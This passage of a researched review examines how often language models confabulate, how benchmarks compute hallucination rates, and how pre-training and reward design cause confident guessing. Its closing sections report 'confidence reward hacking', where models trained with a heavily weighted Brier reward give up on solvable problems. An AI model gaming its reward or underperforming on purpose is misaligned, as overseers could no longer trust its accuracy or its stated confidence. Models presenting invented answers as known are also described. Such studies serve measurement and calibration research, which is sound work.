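Changing the word to "confabulation" doesn't solve that problem, because "confabulation" now has at least four meanings too. Smith and colleagues concede that it is also less familiar. They claim that it does not imply consciousness, but this is questionable because the clinical definition describes a patient who believes a false memory. De Boer and colleagues limit the comparison to observable behaviour, filling gaps and producing a coherent account, and stress that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.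 Some researchers prefer "fabrication", but NIST notes complaints that this word, like "hallucination", attributes human characteristics to machines.

"Confabulation" is still a useful name for one kind of error, but only if it is explicitly defined. "Hallucination" can then be reserved for measures and sources that use that term.

### A working definition

Confabulation is a specific claim produced as if known, without knowledge to support it. "Specific claim" excludes fiction and abstentions, and "as if known" excludes guesses that the model clearly labels as guesses. "Knowledge" here means information from training or the prompt that bears on the answer, even if it is mistaken, so a learned misconception is not a confabulation. A model is also not confabulating if it can say that the ark was Noah's but still answers "two" to the trick question about Moses, or if it has the right answer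 and deliberately gives a false one.

This definition covers an invented birthday that never changes, which Farquhar and colleagues' definition does not. It also applies to a single reply, unlike Kim and colleagues' definition, so an invented answer still counts as confabulation even if the model says "I don't know" in response to another prompt. The drawback is that researchers can't observe missing knowledge directly. Varying answers and failure under every rewording are evidence of it, but not proof. Some measurements of confabulation rates use questions about things that do not exist, which provide the strongest evidence.

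Some cases are hard to classify. A lucky guess fits the definition if the model presents it as known, but graders mark it correct, so error counts leave it out. For example, an invented expansion of "PGGB" is a confabulation even if it matches a real one, but a grader who finds the match would probably accept it. A model that alternates between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D seems to have learned most of the answer and to invent only the last letter. A consistent error could be a misconception or an invention, and telling which may require searching the training data, which few developers publish. To classify the citation with "I think", a study needs to decide before counting which phrases mark a guess.

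## Rates of confabulation

Studies of invented answers usually report one percentage per model, but they divide the errors by different totals: all questions, all answers given, or all questions the model failed to answer correctly. A fourfold difference between two models using one total can be small using another.

### The same errors, counted four ways

In Kalai and colleagues' results on the bare SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Each model left the rest unanswered.

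| Measure | Calculation for GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, of all questions | 20.8 / 100 | 21% | 77% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 20.8 / 36.8 | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 20.8 / 84.0 | 25% | 97% |
| Right minus wrong (points) | 16.0 − 20.8 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini's errors are nearly four times as common as GPT-5-mini's when counted as a share of questions not answered correctly, but only 1.4 times as common as a share of answers given. The second ratio is smaller because GPT-5-mini is wrong more often than right when it answers.

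Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. A company that expects 10,000 questions a day needs to know what share of all questions, including those the model declines, get a wrong answer. If its questions resembled SimpleQA, it would get about 2,080 wrong answers a day from GPT-5-mini and 7,680 from o4-mini. Dividing wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly comes closest to measuring a model's tendency to confabulate, because it estimates how often the model answers when it doesn't know.

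This estimate can be too low, because the total includes questions that the model could have answered correctly but abstained from. When the prompt did not allow abstaining, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right, so it could not answer about 78.2%. When it was allowed to abstain, it got 20.8% wrong. That is 27% of the questions it could not answer, slightly more than the 25% in the table. The gap is larger for a model that often abstains unnecessarily. Model B, from the opening example, gave wrong answers to 5 of the 40 questions it could not answer, or 12.5%. Including the 15 right answers it withheld lowers its rate to 9% (5 of 55).

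None of the four figures is a rate of confabulation in the strict sense, because SimpleQA's grades don't separate inventions from other errors.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones, and trials on leading models kept the set difficult. The models have no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

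Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies with each grade, in that order, the two main measures are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

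The index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A model that always abstained would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

The table shows four of those models. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures, except for Claude 4.1 Opus's index, which the paper gives. The share of answers given excludes partially correct answers.

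| Model (November 2025) | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which launched the benchmark, described hallucination rate as how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. This differs from the chance that a given answer is false. GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's 26%, yet the two models' answers were about equally likely to be false. Haiku abstained far more often, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly, so most of the answers it gave were wrong.

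A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In a ranking from about September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Such a model can reach 1% only by declining or partly answering almost every question it does not get right.

### The figures for late 2026

In October 2026, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test now has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each question once. The results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In October and November, Artificial Analysis announced rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

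The revised test has harder questions, so its rates can't safely be compared with earlier ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Both models were tested before the revision, so the revision can't explain the fall. The apparent rise from GPT-6 Astra's 51% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% may only reflect the harder questions.

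The results page also gives net scores, the new name for the index. A net score s and a hallucination rate h, both on a scale of 100, are enough to recover the share of right answers:

right = 100 × (s + h) / (100 + h)

For Claude Fable 5.1, the page gives accuracy and net score, from which the hallucination rate follows.

| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer |
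|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | about 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the page, but it gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% also came with lower accuracy. Its net score was not in the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

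### Why a knowledgeable model can still guess often

Learning a fact removes a question from the hallucination rate's denominator but doesn't change how the model handles the remaining questions. Suppose a model gets 59 questions right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 36. Its hallucination rate is 5/(5 + 36), or 12%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to skip, the rate rises to 5/(5 + 16), or 24%, even though it makes no new errors.

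A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model guesses recklessly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 80 questions with 80% confidence each and abstains on another 20. It gets 64 right and 16 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 16 out of the 36 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 44%. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, the model was correct to answer all 80. The 16 wrong answers were therefore reasonable risks, although Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused.

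Extreme rates are easier to interpret than intermediate ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 92%, almost never abstained when it lacked the right answer, even though the prompt asked it to. Claude Fable 5.1's 69% could reflect a willingness to guess, overconfidence, or answers that were worth the risk. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing the model's confidence in each answer.

### Terms that do not exist

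When a model answers a question about an invented thing, any error is unlikely to have been learned from its training text. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 such things by combining parts of real names. Replacing "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule" produced "entermolecule chemistry". Joining the common opening "Methods in" to "Intelligent Human" produced an invented conference. A program then discarded every name that appeared in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of text.

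The prompts asked whether a named thing existed, what the name meant, and when or where the thing originated. A second model judged whether each reply abstained, and every other reply counted as a hallucination. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters took the full test. On average, they hallucinated in 33.4% of replies about what a name meant and in 16.2% of replies about whether the thing existed. Averaged across question types, the hallucination rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

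Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when the question presupposes that something exists. The table shows hallucination rates on smaller sets of about 1,000 names each. "Terms" are technical expressions, and "entities" are names of events, works and places.

| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Entity: does it exist? | Entity: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
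| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

GPT-OSS usually rejected a name when asked directly, but explained it more than half the time when asked what it meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern with terms but not with entities, so the wording does not always have this effect. Anyone reporting a single fabrication rate for a model would need to specify which question was used to measure it.

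Some of these "hallucinations" may be sensible interpretations of the invented terms. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" is invented, but levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor could reasonably take the phrase to mean a skin inflammation that it causes. A name that never appears in a large body of text is not an established term, but its parts can still give it a meaning. This problem affects questions about meaning most, so it could account for some of the gap between 33.4% and 16.2%.

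Jung and Gonen also asked models about common real concepts, and found that the models that confabulated least about invented names tended to abstain more on real concepts too. Most models still abstained much more on the invented names, so their caution was at least partly selective.

Invented names are useful mainly as substitutes for rare real ones, because facts about rare names are hard to check in bulk. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real concepts and at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. Testing with invented names therefore gives some indication of how a model responds to questions about obscure subjects.

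These rates are for models without web search, and a chatbot with search may do much better. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because an invented name returns no matches. But a rare real term may return a few poor matches, and some hospitals or government agencies can't allow searches at all.

### Impossible programming requests

Invented names can do direct harm in software, because an attacker can register a package under a name that models tend to invent. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named packages that did not exist, and others asked for mathematically impossible algorithms. The models produced ungrounded code or claims in 54% of their replies and refused in 31%. Most of the other replies were acceptable, such as code that corrected a misspelled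 package name.

Dasu and colleagues checked for over-abstention with 91 similar requests that the models could fulfill. Only one of the 1,547 replies was a wrongful refusal, so the models could have been much more cautious.

The 54% includes replies that warned the user before providing the code anyway. About two thirds of the fabrications, or roughly 36% of all replies, came with no warning. This smaller figure more closely fits the definition of confabulation as a claim "produced as if known".

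Larger models did much better at recognising impossible tasks. Models with at most 7 billion parameters fabricated on 84% of the requests that broke a mathematical or logical limit, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. For packages and features that did not exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can't deduce whether a package called "serde_ultra" exists in the way it can work out that an algorithm is impossible.

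This study also shows how grader error affects a rate. People labelled 138 replies that the automatic judge had also labelled. The judge caught 42 of 45 fabrications (93%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 93 replies (5%). The reported rate would then be:

reported rate = 0.93 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

With the unrounded figures, a true rate of 54% would appear as 53%, but a true rate of 4% would appear as 9%, because most of the flagged replies would be false alarms. So rates as low as Gemini 4 Argon's are meaningful only if the grader makes very few errors. On 120 replies, Jung and Gonen's judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent.

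### Facts missing from a document

Many companies use models to answer questions about their own documents. Here "knowledge" means what the documents contain, and a model fabricates if it supplies a detail that isn't there. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) used templates to generate documents from a database of fictional facts. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others asked for a field that one document lacked. The database contained every fact, so a program could score the replies without a human or a second model.

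Roig tested 35 open models with about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures. The table gives the fabrication rate at each model's best temperature, so the rate in ordinary use would often be higher.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
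| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |
| Median of the 11 models tested at every length | 23% | 22% | 41% |

The lowest rates were 1.2% at 32,000 tokens, 3.2% at 128,000 and 10.3% at 200,000. These figures overstate the effect of length, because the best model at the two shorter lengths was not tested at 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next, which had the lowest rate at 200,000 tokens, already had a rate of 7.0% at 32,000. Among the 11 models tested at every length, the median rate barely changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at 200,000.

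Between the two shorter lengths, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven. A fall doesn't always mean that a model became more careful. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell, but it also became worse at answering questions correctly, and a model that can no longer find information in its documents, and says so, will pass a test about missing facts. GLM 4.7 is a better example of real improvement because its overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, the smallest drop of any model.

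The ability to find facts was largely separate from the ability to avoid inventing them, so a test with only answerable questions would not have shown how often models fabricated. On questions about a single document, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% correctly when the fact was in the document, but fabricated answers to 53% when the fact was missing.

Roig also reports that a temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. This is weak evidence against a temperature of 0, because three of the four settings were above 0, and one of those three would give the lowest rate about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference.

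The test covers one narrow kind of document. It can also count some mix-ups as inventions, since a model asked for a missing field might copy the value from another document.

### False premises and an on-device model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to app developers. The test used 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that does not exist. A reply counted as a confabulation if it gave an answer and stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Apple's model confabulated on 69.1% of the questions (95% interval 60.0% to 77.3%). The rates for three open models of similar size were 26.4% for Gemma, 12.7% for Llama and 7.3% for Ministral.

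The confidence requirement may have favoured the other models. Apple's model almost always stated a confidence near 99, so every answer it gave to a false premise passed the cut-off. An invented answer from Ministral at a confidence of 70 would not have counted. The models also ran on different systems, which Pandey and colleagues acknowledge could affect the comparison, and Apple's had to fit its replies into a fixed structure.

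Apple's model wrongly declined only one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%) but declined 30.9% of the false-premise questions, so it did distinguish between the two kinds. With 30.9% as the hit rate and 0.7% as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 2 and the criterion is about 1.5, where a positive criterion means a bias towards answering. These values are rough because the false-alarm rate is based on a single abstention. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the model fails to recognise when it should not answer, but a strong bias towards answering seems to explain its confabulations better than an inability to tell the questions apart.

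A program graded the replies by searching for set phrases used to decline or to challenge the premise. A reply that corrected the premise in unusual words would count as confabulation, which could inflate any of the four rates.

Many of the invented answers changed from run to run. When Pandey and colleagues drew several answers to each question and abstained if the answers were inconsistent, confident confabulation fell from 75% to 3%. Most of the confabulated answers were therefore also "arbitrary" in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

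### Long answers

These tests give each reply a single grade, and most ask for one short fact. A longer reply may contain dozens of claims, so researchers also have to choose between a rate per claim and a rate per reply. If each claim has a probability r of being invented, independently of the others, the chance that a reply with n claims contains at least one invention is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, a reply with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a reply with 50 has a 64% chance. A model can lower its rate of false claims by padding a reply with true statements, without reducing the number of false claims.

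Invented claims tend to cluster, so the independence assumption is too simple. When Dasu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist, it gave an install command, a usage example and a set of options. These errors all follow from treating the package as real, but a per-claim count would record many errors and a per-reply count would record only one.

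Abstentions can contain false claims too. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that the judge had counted as abstentions on invented names. In 23 of them, the model also made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false. A grader that checks only for abstention counts all 11 as successes.

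## Training and scoring as causes

Kalai and colleagues explain confident errors in two steps. They first prove that a base model produced by pre-training must make some errors if it imitates its training text faithfully. They then make the empirical claim that right-or-wrong scoring gives developers a reason to keep models guessing.

### Writing and judging

The theorem compares writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into valid ones (V) and errors (E), and assume that the training text contains no errors. The judging test is an equal mixture of valid texts from the training distribution and errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if it labels a text valid whenever it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For every model:

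share of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × share of texts it misjudges − |V| / |E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it labels valid and the total probability the training distribution assigns to them. For answers to questions, |V| / |E| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any question.

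The factor of 2 comes from the mixture of valid texts and errors in the judging test. A model that labels an error valid writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. A model can also mislabel valid texts as errors, because it gives each of them too little probability. If δ is small, most of the probability missing from those texts must have gone to errors.

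Suppose 20% of questions ask for birthdays that the training text never mentioned. The model answers all the others correctly, and for the unknown birthdays it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The cut-off is 1/364 because each person has 364 wrong dates. Every date for these people falls below the cut-off, so the model labels them all errors. It mislabels the true dates, which make up 10% of the test. Each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and δ is 0, so the bound is 2 × 10% − 2/364, or 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

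### Facts seen once

Nobody can count the facts missing from a training text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts that appear exactly once. If we shuffle all the birthday mentions in the text, the last one names a new person only if that person's birthday appears just once. So if 20% of the mentions are of birthdays that appear once, the next mention from the same source has about a 20% chance of naming somebody new.

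If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The errors fall on people the training text never mentioned. The 20% is a share of mentions rather than of people, so 80 mentions of ten celebrities and one mention each of 20 other people give a rate of 20%, even though two thirds of the people appear only once.

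The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum for birthdays is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million. For 10,000 examples the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version without questions or abstentions.

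### What the theorem assumes

The bound assumes error-free training text, and false statements in that text would normally add to the model's errors. Other assumptions matter more. The facts must be arbitrary, so that nothing else in the text helps to predict them, and there must be only one way to write each fact. Questions must also follow the same distribution as the training text. Users would see fewer errors than the bound suggests if they asked mainly about celebrities, and more if they asked mainly about obscure people.

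The training text may contain many "I don't know" replies, but they don't depend on what the model has learned. People who write down a birthday usually know it, and a model that imitates them will give dates as often as they do, even when it hasn't learned the right ones. Adding abstentions to the training text therefore doesn't remove the errors.

Some errors have other causes. Publications tend to be mentioned many times, so few should appear only once, yet invented references have been a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. They also cite letter counting, which is hard for a model that reads tokens instead of letters.

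### Two meanings of calibration

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration. They argue that pre-training makes it small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by scaling the probabilities of one group of texts up or down. This kind of calibration concerns the model's distribution over texts, whereas elsewhere in the study of confident errors, calibration usually means that confidence in an answer matches accuracy.

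The birthday example shows the difference if we assume that the training distribution always gives a date and compare the base model with an assistant that knows the same birthdays but says "I don't know" about the rest.

| | Base model | Assistant that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, of all questions | 19.9% | 0% |
| δ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Confidence in the answers it gives | 100% if known, 1/365 if not | 100% |
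| Calibration error of that confidence | 0 | 0 |

An OpenAI preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that a database of answers combined with a calculator could avoid them by replying "I don't know" to any question it can't answer. Both systems have perfectly calibrated confidence, but only the base model is calibrated as an imitation of text. The title "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" is therefore true if "calibrated" refers to imitating text, but false if it refers to confidence.

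The two senses are still related. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated when confidence is measured from the meanings of their sampled answers, although they are trained only to predict tokens. If a base model spreads its answers over 365 dates, that spread can show that it doesn't know the answer, but its training gives it no incentive to abstain.

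### A test with controlled facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026 and lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala.

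The direction of the result fits the theory, but its size isn't a close test. The bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, and Miao and Kearns did not strictly check the inequality because the coefficients varied between models. Each item these models generated also depended only on the one before it, so they could easily combine the start of one film record with the end of another. Such errors come from a poor model, which Kalai and colleagues treat as a separate cause.

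Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies, and again the models made more false statements when more facts appeared only once in training. They also tried to increase δ. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each in the last stage of training T5-Small, hallucination fell by roughly 40% while accuracy on direct questions held about steady. This is consistent with the idea that a model can make fewer errors by imitating its training data less faithfully. However, the same late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Hallucination in those models fell by 8% to 10% when the repetition came first, and repeating examples at both stages had little effect on any model. A model that repeats a few true biographies more often will also make fewer false statements without having learned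 more facts.

### Why guessing pays

The theorem covers only base models. To explain why assistants still guess, Kalai and colleagues point to scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. However low the model's confidence, some guess has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. This is Chow's rule with no penalty for errors, which puts the threshold at 0.

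To see how common such scoring is, they reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025.

| Benchmarks | How a reply is graded | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Match with the correct result | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match | None |
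| IFEval | A program checks whether instructions were followed | None |
| SWE-bench | The code passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model gives 1 to 10 points | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its scoring instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations. The ten tests are a selection of influential ones, not a random sample, and abstention hardly matters on some of them, such as IFEval, which includes tasks like writing a summary without commas. But the finding that popular tests give no credit for admitting ignorance is hard to dispute.

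### Is this why models guess?

Even if benchmarks reward guessing, they may not be the reason models guess. Developers normally run benchmarks on models they have already trained, so scores can affect models only indirectly. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, algorithms and model versions. In their experiment, checking two answers for consistency reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy could reject the check. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has done so.

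Scoring also encourages guessing more directly, through training rewards. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining. If this is the main route, new leaderboards will help only if developers also change their training rewards. The distinction between public benchmarks and private training matters here because three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which sets its own training rewards.

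All developers face the same pressure from scoring, so it also can't explain why their models differ so much. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often on SimpleQA than o4-mini, although both came from OpenAI, and hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience vary widely between models. Scoring could still make every model guess more, but developers can evidently resist that pressure.

Both imitation and reward training seem to make language models commit more high-confidence errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted these errors in the open Tülu 3 model at successive stages of training. They rose from 63 to 258, or from 0.28% to 1.16%, after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model only imitates examples and receives no rewards. Training on preferences and on right-or-wrong rewards then multiplied such errors by up to 13.7 in the model families studied.

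Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. Such a student would stop bluffing if the exam announced a heavy penalty for errors, but many of the smaller models hardly react to announced penalties. This is stronger evidence against the idea that models bluff deliberately than against the idea that scoring incentives cause them to guess, because a model that has never lost points for an error may have learned to answer regardless of the penalty.

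I would expect the best evidence to come from training the same model with different rewards and comparing the results.

### What post-training does to confidence

The preprint reproduces a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. A summary of a talk by co-author Vempala uses stronger language, describing post-training as "destroying calibration".

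In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern when they trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated a larger model's correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it received rewards for correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions, and the larger model supplied a target for every token. Their measure of confidence is higher when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens.

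The table shows how well the model's confidence before any reasoning predicted whether it would solve a problem. It also compares a majority vote over all sampled solutions with a vote over the most confident 10% of them.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
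| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence was misleading at the start of its reasoning but most useful at the end. Distillation had the opposite effect, and late in the reasoning the distilled model was more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. Supervised fine-tuning gave the clearest signal midway through the reasoning. Stopping the fine-tuned model's low-confidence solutions early raised its accuracy on one competition set from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens.

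The model trained by reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.320, which means that it ranked problems by difficulty backwards. Reversing the ranking would give 0.680, the best figure in the column, so the model's scores still carried information about difficulty, although Li and colleagues conclude that it is worse at judging it. The study covers only one small model and mathematics, and what they call calibration is mostly discrimination, so the study doesn't show whether post-training makes confidence too high.

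### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Their model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and then receives:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, so for any given answer the best report is the true chance p of being right. An honest report then earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

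They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Before training, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
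| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward has an ECE of 0.37, equal to its error rate, as would happen if it always stated 100% confidence. Its calibration still improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose, but it worsened on the other datasets. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, and reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10.

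Part of the improvement comes from lower average confidence. The new model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while always reporting 62%, its accuracy, would have scored about 0.24. Its confidence did help somewhat to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.69). Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE only to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt. On unfamiliar questions, the new model still sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. It also got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, because the reward improves the confidence attached to an answer but doesn't make the model withhold it.

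### Rewards that make giving up pay

A reward that combines correctness with the Brier score can favor deliberately wrong answers if the Brier term has too much weight. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its probability of being correct, p, earns −p(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. If the Brier term counts double, honest answering earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative when p is between 0 and one half, so the model would earn more by giving up and reporting 0% confidence, which earns 0.

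Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it happens in practice. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA. The logarithmic penalty is another proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
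|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With double Brier, the model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones. Some models eventually replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Chow's rule recommends skipping questions with less than an even chance of success when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, so part of this "hacking" is sensible abstention. But the reward is the same for "Unknown" and for an invented answer with 0% confidence. Double Brier also reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of advanced mathematics problems. The model had learned to give up on problems it could have solved, since the correctness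 reward produced right answers to 53% of the easy ones.

Tan and colleagues proved which rewards never give a model an incentive to answer wrongly. Most of these rewards kept accuracy close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone. But one, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic rules, lowered accuracy on the easy mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, so the proof doesn't guarantee successful training.

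Across three small models, the correctness-only reward generally produced the most overconfidence. This supports the claim that right-or-wrong scoring affects confidence. The reward does not depend on the confidence the model states, so it creates no incentive to exaggerate, and the overconfidence is a side effect of training for accuracy.

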